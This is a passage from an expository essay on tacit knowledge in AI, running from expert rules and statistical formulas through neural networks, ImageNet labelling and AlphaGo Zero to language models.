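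The researchers first chose 41 features of the plants and their surroundings, such as the month, the rainfall and whether the leaves had spots. They then wrote one set of rules from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. These rules gave 80 per cent of the weight to the main signs of a disease and 20 per cent to supporting signs. For powdery mildew, the main signs were abnormal leaves, mildew on the upper surface of the leaf, and an outbreak in August or September. The supporting signs were low rainfall and a temperature that was at least normal. A plant with all the main signs and one of the two supporting signs scored

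0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9

The program received a few hundred cases that pathologists had diagnosed. For each disease, it looked for combinations of features that fitted cases of that disease but not cases of the others. One of its combinations for purple seed stain was normal leaves with abnormal seeds of normal size.

Michalski and his colleagues tested both sets of rules on 340 cases:

| | Experts' stated rules | Rules learned from cases |
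|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| No diagnosis | 2.1% | 0% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The experts' rules nearly always listed the right disease among the possible diagnoses but often ranked another one above it. This fits Dawes's evidence, since the pathologists had named useful signs and the errors came mainly from how the rules combined them.

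The comparison was somewhat unfair to the pathologists because the researchers had picked features that a grower could report without training or a microscope. The experts therefore had to describe their diagnoses in terms they might not have chosen. Some of their rules may also have contained mistakes. *Soybean data explanation* (Bloedorn, 1992) reports Marion Edwards's check of a public copy of the data. The experts' rule for one root disease required low rainfall, but rainfall was high in all ten cases of that disease in the copy. For one leaf disease, the experts' rule required normal or high rainfall, while the learned rule required normal or low. Edwards could not reproduce the published results, and the copy differed from Michalski's original data, so it is unclear whether the rules or the records were wrong. An error in writing down a rule would lower the experts' score without showing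 that they had knowledge they could not state.

Despite these doubts, the learned rules were written out, so people could read and check them, and they matched the pathologists' diagnoses better than the pathologists' own account did. For this task and these features, the knowledge could be put into rules, though asking the experts was not the best way to get them.

### Noticing the cues

People still did much of the work before the program started. They had decided that it mattered which side of a leaf the mildew was on, and somebody had to look at the plant and record the side. Dawes thought that experts "are much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

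His best example was Hillel Einhorn's study of 193 patients who had died of Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Expert doctors examined tissue samples, recorded several features of each and then rated how severe the disease was overall. These ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival. Although rating severity is not quite the same as predicting survival, the doctors had evidently seen things in the samples that mattered and failed to use them in their overall judgement.

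Experts sometimes notice cues that nobody has recorded. Kahneman and Klein describe research by Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter on nurses who cared for newborn babies. The nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests did, but at first could not say how. The researchers took them back through particular incidents and identified a range of signs. Some were missing from the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A formula fitted to the hospital's existing records could not have used signs missing from those records.

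Meehl himself gave an example of a fact that no formula would include. Suppose an equation predicts that a professor will very probably go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that he has just broken his leg. Anyone would drop the prediction. Dreyfus raised the same difficulty with his example of a racehorse allergic to goldenrod. But experts who are free to overrule a formula may see exceptions where there are none. In the studies Meehl reviewed, they usually had extra information and their forecasts were still worse. Dawes added that making exceptions can be unfair, because a committee that admits a student with a low score for some special talent turns away someone with a higher score whose talents it may never have looked for.

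### When to trust an expert's intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree about intuition, but agreed that it deserves trust under two conditions. The situation must contain regularities that make it predictable, and the person must have had enough chance to learn them. Confidence is not a reliable sign that either condition holds. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would do. He continued to feel sure even after results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless.

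Chick sexers meet both conditions, because male and female chicks really do differ and the sexers can soon find out whether they were right. An admissions committee meets them less well, because a student's career depends partly on luck and the committee may wait years to learn how it turned out. In Dawes's table, the judges did by far the best with the ellipses, where the values followed an exact rule and people learned the answer after every guess. Even there, the formulas fitted to their guesses did better, so an intuition can deserve trust and still be less accurate than a formula that uses the same cues.

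### Deciding what counts as success

Each of these comparisons also needed a standard for the right answer. The soybean program was judged against a pathologist's diagnosis, and predictions about graduate students were judged against a grade or a professor's rating. Dawes recognized that universities really want something else, which he called "professional self-actualization." He admitted that nobody had a precise definition of it or could measure it until perhaps 20 years after a student had finished. Grades capture far less than that, so the finding that formulas predict grades better than people do does not settle whether formulas choose better scholars.

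In 1974 the police in Denver, Colorado, wanted a new type of bullet, and the proposal set off a public dispute. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman separated what a bullet should do from what each bullet did. The policymakers named three concerns: whether the bullet would stop someone from shooting back, how likely it was to cause serious injury, and how likely it was to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts rated the available bullets on each. The policymakers could not agree on how much each concern should count, so Hammond and Adelman weighted all three equally. They found a bullet that was better at stopping people than the one in use and less likely to injure them, and the city council accepted it. Dawes noted that only eight bullets were serious candidates, because every other bullet was no better than one of these on any concern and worse on at least one. Any sensible weighting would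 have picked one of the eight, but people first had to decide what the bullet should do.

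## Neural networks, from Dreyfus's second objection to AlphaGo Zero, 1986 to 2020

The formulas that psychologists fitted to experts' decisions worked on test scores, and the soybean program worked on features that somebody had already noticed and recorded. Unlike either of these, a neural network can start from a photograph of a leaf, because training adjusts both what it measures in the photograph and how it combines the measurements. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential account of how to train networks with several layers, and many researchers who had tired of writing rules started using them.

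### How a network learns from labelled examples

A digital picture is a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The network's first layer multiplies these numbers by adjustable values called weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The next layer does the same to the first layer's results, using its own weights. The last layer produces a probability for each possible label. Researchers call this calculation the forward pass.

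Training also needs a loss, the formula for how wrong an answer is. For labelled pictures it is usually cross-entropy:

loss = −log p

Here p is the probability the network gave to the correct label, and the logarithm is natural. If p is 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If p is 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. For each weight, the training program calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This method is called gradient descent.

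Suppose a very small network has to decide whether a photograph of a wood contains a tank. To keep the arithmetic short, it receives two numbers instead of a grid. The first, x₁, is 1 if the photograph contains a tank-shaped outline and −1 if it does not. The second, x₂, is 1 if the photograph is bright and −1 if it is dark. The network calculates

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂
p(tank) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ)

Both weights start at 0. The first photograph shows a tank in sunshine, so x₁ and x₂ are both 1. The network gives s = 0 and a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. When the right answer is "tank", the loss changes with each weight at a rate of (p − 1) times the input. Here that rate is −0.5 for both weights, so raising either one would lower the loss. With a step size of 0.2, training raises each weight by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. For the same photograph, s is now 0.2, the probability of a tank is 0.55 and the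 loss is 0.60.

This step raised the weight on brightness as much as the weight on the outline, because a single sunny photograph of a tank doesn't show which of them matters. Training repeats the step over many photographs.

A network with only one layer of weights cannot learn some simple rules. Suppose a network switches on when the weighted sum of its two inputs exceeds a threshold t, and it should do so only when exactly one input is on. When both inputs are off, the sum is 0 and the network must stay off, so t cannot be negative. It must switch on for either input alone, so the weights w₁ and w₂ must each exceed t. Since t is not negative, w₁ + w₂ also exceeds t, and the network wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind for single-layer networks, and most AI researchers took the proofs as evidence against neural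 networks in general.

Extra layers between the input and the output remove this limit. But nobody has specified what these middle layers should produce, so it is hard to know how to change their weights. Backpropagation, the method that spread in 1986, starts with the error at the output and works backwards, calculating how much each earlier weight contributed to it.

### The Dreyfus brothers on networks

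In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed the return of neural networks, an approach they thought AI had abandoned too early. Frank Rosenblatt, who built an early network called the perceptron in the 1950s, had argued that it was easier to describe a physical system that learns than to describe intelligent behaviour well enough to program it. The brothers thought that rule-based AI's fifteen years of trouble with common sense had proved him right.

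Neural networks also gave the Dreyfus brothers a better answer to critics who had asked what could produce expert behaviour if not rules. *Mind over Machine* had suggested that the brain might store something like holograms of past situations, an idea that Dreyfus (1992), in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, called "somewhat vague and implausible". A trained network was a working system that responded to a new situation as it had learned to respond to similar ones. People gave it situations and the right responses, without having to supply rules that connected them.

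The brothers also concluded that some skills may have no theory behind them, meaning no set of features and principles that explains how to perform them. Hinton had trained a network on family relationships. A few of its middle units roughly matched ideas that people use, such as generation and nationality, but most matched nothing that has a name. Dreyfus also cited NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud. He said that researchers who trained it several times from different random weights found no consistent features in its middle layer.

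NETtalk is weaker evidence than Dreyfus thought. Its builders, Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, reported in 1987 that the weights differed completely between three trained copies of the network. But when they grouped the patterns of activity in the middle layer, they found much the same arrangement in all three, with vowels separate from consonants, though nobody had built that arrangement in. So when a network learns a skill from examples, this shows only that the people who train it don't have to describe the skill's structure first. The skill may still have a structure that can be described.

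The brothers welcomed neural networks but raised a second objection. A network is useful only if it generalises, meaning that it handles new cases of the same type in the same way. "What counts as the same type?" they asked. A number series in an intelligence test can be continued in more than one way, and people agree on one answer because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A network that gives a surprising answer may have been following a different definition of the type all along, like Wittgenstein's pupil, who is told to keep adding 2 and counts 1,000, 1,004, 1,008.

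Dreyfus thought our sense of similarity comes partly from our bodies. People see a thing and its mirror image as alike. If a machine treated mirror images as different but grouped everything with a patch of red on it, we would call it unteachable.

He also doubted that a machine could work out what is relevant from facts alone. He imagined a baseball manager who sends in a substitute with the lower batting average of two players. The manager explains that the substitute does better in day games, and the owner objects that he does worse against left-handed pitchers. They could always cite more statistics, but these would not settle which facts matter in this game.

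The Dreyfus brothers argued that if designers restricted a network to sensible generalisations, the good sense would be the designers' and would fail wherever the context changed. Without such restrictions, they thought, a network might need a structure like the brain's, as well as human needs, emotions and a body, to generalise sensibly.

Dreyfus argued in 1992 that even a neural network's learning was "almost illusory", because the intelligence comes from whoever decides which examples are good ones. In 1973, for instance, the oil crisis changed the economy so much that a trainer might not have known the right answers to teach. Dreyfus was right that a network trained on labels cannot discover that the labels are out of date. But his conclusion is too strong, because someone who labels a chick as male doesn't explain how to tell, and that is most of what a trainee has to learn.

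### Tanks and sunshine

The most famous illustration of the brothers' objection is a story Dreyfus told in 1992. The US Army wanted a network to recognise tanks partly hidden in a forest. Researchers photographed the forest without tanks one day and with tanks on a later day, then trained a network to tell the two sets apart. It also succeeded on photographs they had kept out of the training, but it failed on new pictures taken in the same forest. Somebody eventually realised that the network had learned to detect shadows, because the original pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and the others from a cloudy one.

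The tank experiment probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of the story, which differ on the decade, the country, whether the tanks were real or plywood, and whether the sun was shining on the tanks or on the empty woods. None leads back to a report of the experiment. In an article published the same year as his book, Dreyfus and his brother called the story a "legend", but the book does not use that word.

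The story most likely began with a question that Edward Fredkin, a computer scientist, recalled asking at a talk in the early 1960s about a network that detected tanks. He suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. In 1964, Laveen Kanal and a colleague described a real Army project from about that time, but they had processed their photographs in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. Kanal remembered the method working so well that the Army made the results classified.

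The logic of the story holds even though the events are doubtful. If 50 training photographs show tanks in sunshine and another 50 show empty woods under cloud, the rules "answer yes if there is a tank" and "answer yes if it is sunny" both score 100 per cent. Holding some photographs back as a test does not help to tell the rules apart, because all the photographs come from the same two days. The tank rule would still score 100 per cent on photographs of tanks under cloud and empty woods in sunshine, but the sunshine rule would score 0.

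The two-weight network described earlier would have ended up between these rules. Training on the 100 photographs would have raised both weights equally, so on the new photographs they would have cancelled out, giving a probability of 0.5. A network that starts from the whole picture could easily do worse, since average brightness is much simpler to calculate than the outline of a half-hidden tank.

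In 1996 David Wolpert proved a general result of this kind, one of several known as "no free lunch" theorems. If every way of labelling the unseen cases is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on them on average. The example has two unseen kinds of photograph, which makes four possible ways of labelling them:

| Right answer for a tank under cloud | Right answer for an empty wood in sunshine | Correct answers from the tank rule | Correct answers from the sunshine rule |
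|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 2 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 2 |
| No | No | 1 | 1 |

Each rule gets half the answers right on average. We prefer the tank rule because we know the question was about tanks, and the training photographs did not contain that information.

The theorem supports the brothers' premise that a learner needs some preference among the generalisations that fit its examples, but not their suggestion that this preference has to come from a human body and human needs. A hundred photographs in which tanks and weather varied independently would have ruled out sunshine as a cue. The brothers could reply that somebody has to think of the weather first, and that a set of photographs might contain any number of other coincidences.

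Researchers have since documented real cases of what they call shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. In a column for Communications of the ACM, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati noted that surgical ink marks beside harmless moles could mislead a commercially approved system for detecting skin cancer. In the 2019 study that showed this, the system correctly cleared about 84 per cent of harmless moles without ink and about 46 per cent of the same moles with it. Doctors tend to mark moles that worry them, so ink had presumably often accompanied cancer in the system's training pictures.

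Such failures are usually partial. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a 2011 study by Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros, who trained older kinds of image classifier on one collection of photographs and tested them on another. Accuracy at recognising cars fell from 57 to 36 per cent. The classifiers had learned something about cars as well as some peculiarities of the first collection.

Engineers also found an easy way to discourage some shortcuts. They train the network on altered copies of each picture, made brighter or darker, shifted a little to one side, or flipped left to right, all with the original label. The network learns to rely little on overall brightness and to treat mirror images as alike, the similarity that Dreyfus traced to our bodies. But it learns this because people decided that brightness and left-right direction do not matter for the task, and wrote a program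 to alter the pictures accordingly. Flipping would be a mistake for a network that reads text, since it turns a "b" into a "d".

### AlexNet, 2012

For twenty years after Dreyfus's book, networks remained one method among several. Opinion changed with a competition based on ImageNet, a collection of photographs that Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues had gathered from the web. Entrants received about 1.2 million photographs, each with one of 1,000 labels, and had to label new photographs. They could make five guesses for each, and if all five were wrong, that counted as an error.

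The leading entries in the first two years used measurements designed by people, such as the directions of the edges in each small patch of the picture. A statistical method then learned how to combine them. The winner in 2011 had an error rate of about 26 per cent. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered AlexNet, a network with eight layers and about 60 million weights, trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. Its error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 26.2 for the next best entry. By 2015 the best network had reached 3.6 per cent. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who tested himself after practising on 500 of the pictures, had an error rate of 5.1 per cent.

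Dawes had said that experts are better at selecting and coding information than at combining it, and in every successful system up to then, people had done the selecting. AlexNet was given only pixels. Its first layer learned to detect edges and patches of colour, and its later layers built on these to tell apart more than a hundred breeds of dog. Nobody had programmed in the features that distinguish one terrier from another, and few of the people involved could have described them.

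Its designers did build in one assumption about pictures, through a technique called convolution. A unit in the first layer looks at a square of 11 by 11 points in three colours, so it has 363 weights, and the network applies those same weights at about 3,000 places in the picture. The network can therefore detect a pattern anywhere in the picture once it has learned to detect it in one corner. This assumption draws on knowledge about the visible world, since moving an object does not change what it is, but it applies equally to every kind of object.

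Autor (2014), an economist at MIT, argued in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* that computers had been unable to do many jobs because programmers cannot spell out what people know only tacitly. He called this obstacle "Polanyi's paradox". Computers had therefore replaced people mostly in work that follows explicit rules, such as bookkeeping, and had replaced few cleaners or managers.

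He wrote that one way around the paradox was to simplify the surroundings until the task needed no tacit skill. Amazon's warehouse robots carried whole shelves across a flat floor to human workers, who did the picking. Google's self-driving car of the time compared what it sensed with highly detailed maps that people had prepared by hand, and it signaled the driver to take over if the road did not match.

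The other way was machine learning, which Autor illustrated with recognising a chair. A programmer might require legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no arms or no legs, and a rule that makes these optional would also count tables as chairs. A learning program instead uses many pictures that people have labelled, known as "ground truth", to infer which attributes make the label "chair" more likely.

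Autor was not sure how far this would go. A chair is made for a person to sit on, he argued, and a program that learns only from appearances might classify a traffic cone as one. Dreyfus had made a similar point in 1979 about chairs, bodies and tiredness. The argument fairly described the image classifiers of 2014, but the limitation was not permanent. Language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text, can now explain why a traffic cone makes a poor seat.

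### What a single label leaves out

ImageNet's labels came from a procedure and were not simply facts about the pictures, as Autor's phrase "ground truth" suggests. Its builders searched the web for the name of each category and then asked online workers whether each result contained that kind of object. *From ImageNet to Image Classification (2020)* points out that the workers were told to ignore any other objects, so a photograph of a desk with a computer on it could be labelled "desk" or "monitor", depending on which search had found it. Sometimes the label did not even match the most prominent object. Because the workers only confirmed or rejected the label in front of them, they had little chance to correct it.

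The cross-entropy loss treats the single label as the only correct answer. If a photograph shows both a desk and a monitor but is labelled "desk", a network that divides its probability equally between the two has a loss of 0.69, the same as if it had given half its probability to "giraffe" instead of "monitor". Suppose that 70 per cent of such photographs are labelled "desk" and 30 per cent "monitor". The network gets the lowest average loss by giving "desk" a probability of 0.7 and "monitor" 0.3. Those numbers reflect how ImageNet's builders collected the pictures rather than what the pictures show.

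Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, asked whether recent progress on the benchmark came partly from networks getting better at predicting such habits. They collected new, more careful labels for the test photographs, allowing more than one per picture. Newer networks had improved substantially less when measured against these labels than against the original ones.

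Beyer and colleagues also found that the best networks, though trained on labels of the original kind, now matched the careful annotators' new labels more closely than the original labels did. Goldberg's models of clinical psychologists had similarly outperformed the psychologists. In both cases, fitting a model to human judgments averaged out their random errors but not the habits the judges shared.

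Other researchers have measured how much the single label misses. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset (2024)* reports that people who relabelled 40 per cent of the test photographs found more than one valid label for over 21 per cent of them. In another study, five workers looked at each suspect picture and could not agree on about 11 per cent. For *When does dough become a bagel? (2022)*, experts reviewed every remaining mistake of leading networks and rated how serious each one was, which the usual score ignores. They also merged overlapping categories. According to *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement (2024)*, nearly half the apparent mistakes they reviewed were valid answers, while about 40 per cent were mistakes that any reviewer could easily see.

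*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever (2026)* continues the relabelling with another version of the test set, which has several labels per picture, a box around each object and revised definitions of the categories. It also traces the old errors into newer tests that researchers had built from ImageNet. Although anyone can say what is in a photograph, the disagreements that remained as the networks improved were about where one category ends and another begins, or which of several objects counts. Somebody has to settle these questions by judgement and then write down the answers.

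### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

Board games do not have this problem, because the rules settle who has won. In 1965 Dreyfus had put go beside chess among the activities that digital computers could handle only to a small extent. Go players take turns to place stones on a 19 by 19 board and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 possible moves at a typical turn, so looking six moves ahead gives

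250⁶ ≈ 244 trillion sequences

whereas the figure for chess is 729 million. Nobody managed to write a good formula for scoring go positions, as Deep Blue's builders had for chess, and strong players often say that a move simply looks right.

DeepMind's AlphaGo learned this from examples. For the first version, DeepMind trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, using about 30 million positions from games played online. The players did not have to explain their moves. The network then improved by playing against itself, and a second network learned to predict the winner from a position. These networks guided a search towards moves worth examining. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one.

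*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) described the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which used no records of human games. It started with random weights and played only against itself. Its single network takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each possible move and a number v between −1 and 1 that estimates who will win.

Before each move, the program uses the network to explore how the game might continue, 1,600 times in about 0.4 seconds. It divides its attention between moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has hardly tried. The moves it ends up exploring most are usually better than those the network would have picked at a glance. The program plays to the end of the game, applies the rules to find the winner, and adjusts the network to reduce

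loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term compares the network's forecast, v, with the result, z, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network gave v = 0.2 to a position that led to a win, this term is 0.8², or 0.64. The second term is a cross-entropy like the one for pictures, except that the search supplies the right answer. Here p is the probability the network gave to each move, and π is the share the search gave it. If the search gave two moves shares of 70% and 30% and the network gave them 50% each, this term is 0.69. It would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the search. The last term keeps the weights, θ, from growing too large. An improved network makes the next round of searches stronger, and those searches give the network better moves to learn from.

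After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version that had beaten Lee. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used much the same method as Zero, but also used human games and hand-designed features.

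To test the value of human examples, Silver and colleagues trained an identical network only on experts' moves. It remained better than AlphaGo Zero's network at predicting professionals' moves, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours. A system that learns to match experts also learns their mistakes. During training, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered corner sequences that professionals use, then later dropped some of them for previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn about ladders, long chains of captures that beginners learn in their first lessons.

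Without any search, the large network scored 3,055 on the rating scale for go programs by playing the move it rated highest, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui. So a player can be very good while choosing moves at a glance, as the Dreyfus brothers said of human masters. With search, the network's rating rose to 5,185, which suggests that deliberate exploration adds a great deal even to strong intuition.

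Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) quoted the computer scientist Satinder Singh as saying that such systems "can perform much better than those that rely on human expertise". This is plainly true in go. Whether it is true elsewhere depends on a point Dreyfus made in 1992, that learning from rewards needs no teacher who knows the right answer. He preferred it to learning from labels for that reason, and described a backgammon program that had reached the level of a good tournament player by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself.

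Dreyfus doubted that reinforcement learning would go far, because nobody knew how to make it generalise to new situations, and in games he was wrong about this. He also objected that someone has to supply the rule that determines the reward. In games, he wrote, "the objective nature of the problem dictates the rule". Most of what people do has no such rule, he argued, and people do not need one because their feelings tell them whether they are acting appropriately, but a programmer would have to write one for a machine. This objection applies however powerful the learning method is, so AlphaGo Zero does not answer it. Researchers later tried to avoid writing the rule by training a reward model on people's judgements.

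### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (the study of how machines learn from rewards), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that AI researchers had made the same mistake for 70 years. They build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. Eventually someone overtakes them with a general method that can use much more computation, which keeps getting cheaper. Sutton named two such methods, search and learning.

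Sutton's examples were chess, go, speech recognition and vision. In a 1970s competition, speech programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that contained much less of it. Vision researchers had spent years designing ways to find edges and basic shapes, and neural networks had made these methods obsolete. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex to write down, and that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

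Polanyi and Dreyfus would have agreed with the first half of that conclusion. They thought it counted against artificial intelligence, while Sutton saw it as a reason to let machines learn.

The history mostly fits Sutton's argument, though chess is a less tidy example than he suggested, because people chose the features Deep Blue used to judge positions. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019), objecting that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere, such as into the design of the network. His main example was convolution, where people build in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, so the network does not have to learn it. Sutton had himself mentioned convolution as one of the few notions that modern vision systems still use. The two disagree about how much a few very general assumptions should count, but these assumptions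 are a tiny amount of knowledge to write down compared with what went into MYCIN or Cyc.

A more serious gap is that all four of Sutton's examples have an agreed way to score the result: a won game, a correct transcript, a matching label. His lesson is about how to reach a goal once people have set one, and it gives no reason to think that more computation will supply the goal.

### What people still wrote down

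AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero needed far less from people than an expert system did, but they did need some things:

| What people supplied | AlexNet | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 1,000 labels | The legal moves |
| What counts as success | The label on each photograph, which workers had checked under written instructions | The rules for ending and scoring a game |
| Examples | 1.2 million labelled photographs | None |
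| Loss | Cross-entropy | Error in forecasting the winner, plus difference from the search |
| What makes no difference | Position in the picture, left-right direction, small changes of colour | Turning or reflecting the board |

Nothing in the table describes what a terrier looks like or what makes a good move. The rules of go fit on a page, and nothing AlphaGo Zero did has required anyone to revise them. ImageNet's list of labels is also short and looked just as definite in 2012, but people have since been revising both the list and the labels on the pictures.

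Kambhampati thought that the success of machine learning had made researchers unwilling to write down even the knowledge they could. In his column for Communications of the ACM, he agreed that learning was the right approach to recognising faces or voices, where our knowledge is tacit. But plenty of knowledge is explicit, especially about things that people have designed, and he thought researchers were refusing to use it. He had heard of companies that turned their standard procedures into training examples so that a system could learn them back from the examples. He compared this to joining a company, declining all advice about how things are done there, and trying to work it out by watching.

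One of his examples is not quite fair. He complained that a system learned to solve Rubik's Cube from billions of examples instead of using the puzzle's simple rules. The system did use the rules, because it produced its examples by scrambling a solved cube with legal moves. It was not given human advice on how to solve the puzzle, and AlphaGo Zero had shown that leaving out such advice can produce a better player.

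His complaint is stronger where people need a system to follow a particular rule, or need to see why it reached a decision. A hospital that forbids a certain drug for young children wants the rule to hold every time, and a network that learned it from past prescriptions may also have learned the exceptions and mistakes in them. Stating the rule is also quicker than collecting thousands of examples of it.

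The skin cancer system shows why experts' willingness to state their explicit knowledge is not always enough. Any dermatologist could have told its developers that ink on the skin is not a sign of cancer. But nobody would think to write that down for a human trainee, and the developers had no reason to ask until someone discovered what the network was doing.

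## What language models learned from text, 2020 to 2026

What people write depends on a great deal that they leave unsaid. In 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a neural network with 175 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. It could translate, answer questions and write passable news stories without separate training for any of these tasks. Its successors handle much of the everyday language that Dreyfus thought a program could handle only if it shared people's background.

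### Why predicting the next word teaches so much

During training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, it predicts tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words.) The loss is −log p, as it was for labelled pictures, but p is now the probability the model gave to the word that comes next in the text. The right answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label anything, and checking a prediction takes no skill beyond comparing two words.

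Suppose a story continues Bar-Hillel's example with "The box was in the pen, so John climbed over the rail." A model that treats the pen as an enclosure might give "rail" a probability of 0.2, for a loss of 1.6. One that treats it as a writing tool might give 0.001, for a loss of 6.9. Training pushes the model towards the first reading, though the story's author never says which kind of pen it is.

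Unstated assumptions affect the loss in the same way. A man watching his daughter learn to walk is more likely to smile than to yawn, and Cyc's staff had to write several rules to capture that connection. Reports of horse races often mention an injured jockey and almost never the colour of the stable door, so a model must learn what people consider relevant to predict them well. It must also learn style, because a contract and a letter to a friend about the same debt continue differently.

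A model trained to predict the next word learns to match what people wrote, which is not always the sensible answer. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) describe a test by the writer Nikhil Anand. He told GPT-4o that a dead cat had been put in a box with a radioactive isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as if this were Schrödinger's thought experiment, in which the cat starts out alive. Companies train chat models further after this first stage, so such mistakes do not come purely from next-word prediction, but one would expect them from a system that has read the standard puzzle thousands of times.

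### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In a 2010 book, Collins divided tacit knowledge into three kinds according to why people do not state it. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* summarises his view of which kinds people could make explicit.

| Kind | Why people do not state it | Example | Can it become explicit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Nobody has had the occasion or the wish to | Where to mount one part of a laser | Yes |
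| Somatic | It depends on how the body and brain work | Riding a bicycle | Yes, in the sense that a machine could reproduce it |
| Collective | It belongs to a community and changes with it | Which physics papers deserve attention | Not in the foreseeable future |

Several laboratories tried to copy the laser from circuit diagrams. Its capacitor was the size of a car battery, so people naturally stood it on the bench. This made the wire from the capacitor to the upper electrode too long, and the laser failed. Scientists who had spent time with a group whose laser worked tended to copy its arrangement, with the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode. They could do this without knowing that a long wire has too much inductance, which slows a sudden pulse of current. Physicists later understood the reason and wrote it down. Collins and Thorne add that science keeps producing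 new knowledge of this kind, so some of it is always unwritten.

A language model could collect some tacit knowledge by asking questions. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that questioned the staff of 864 simulated companies about an undocumented table of data. The model recovered the full description about 95 per cent of the time, often without reaching the one specialist who had known everything at the start. However, the staff were also language models, and the researchers had given them the facts. Real employees may not realise they know anything worth mentioning, which was the difficulty with the capacitor.

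Robots provide evidence about somatic tacit knowledge. In November 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π*0.6, a system that controls robot arms. People first demonstrated each task by remote control. The robots then practised, while people took over to correct some mistakes and marked attempts as successes or failures. The robots learned to make espresso, assemble boxes and fold laundry in real homes. On some of the hardest tasks, practice more than doubled how much they got done in a given time and roughly halved their failures.

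The robots folded shirts without anyone having to describe how to grip one, which fits Collins's view that a machine can reproduce bodily skill. Cheng holds that no rules can capture a skill in which every variable depends on the others. The robots' success does not refute this, because it shows only that nobody needed such rules. The robots still needed people who could demonstrate the task and recognise a properly folded shirt.

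### Judgement that scientists share in conversation

Collins and Thorne's main argument is about collective knowledge. Collins once sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor who claimed that the standard detectors could not work. One physicist called it professionally done and said, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper." The group still chose not to pursue it. They said, among other reasons, that they had never heard of the journal or the author, that the journal's authors kept citing one another, and that the paper was a typical crank attack on relativity.

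Collins and Thorne argue that years of apprenticeship and talk in small, closed groups teach scientists to tell promising new ideas from hopeless ones. Language models learn mostly from writing and take no part in these conversations. There may be almost nothing written yet about the newest ideas in a science, so a model has no reliable way to make this judgement.

Most of the reasons the physicists gave, though, concern the written record. A model trained on the literature could learn that a journal is obscure or that its authors mostly cite themselves. Collins and Thorne accept this possibility, but object that judging papers by such statistics would rule out every radical idea. The physicists take a similar risk, and one of them volunteered that they might be missing "an unknown Einstein".

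A model may be able to learn how people judge from their decisions, without access to the conversations behind them. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts. The judgements included paper acceptances, prizes, editors' selections and readers' votes, and came from seven fields, among them mathematics, law and fiction. In every field, models trained on the texts and judgements predicted people's judgements better than written criteria did. The difference was largest in peer review and creative writing, and it tended to grow with the number of people judging. Collins's idea of collective knowledge would suggest this growth, although Spangher and colleagues do not claim that the difference is tacit knowledge.

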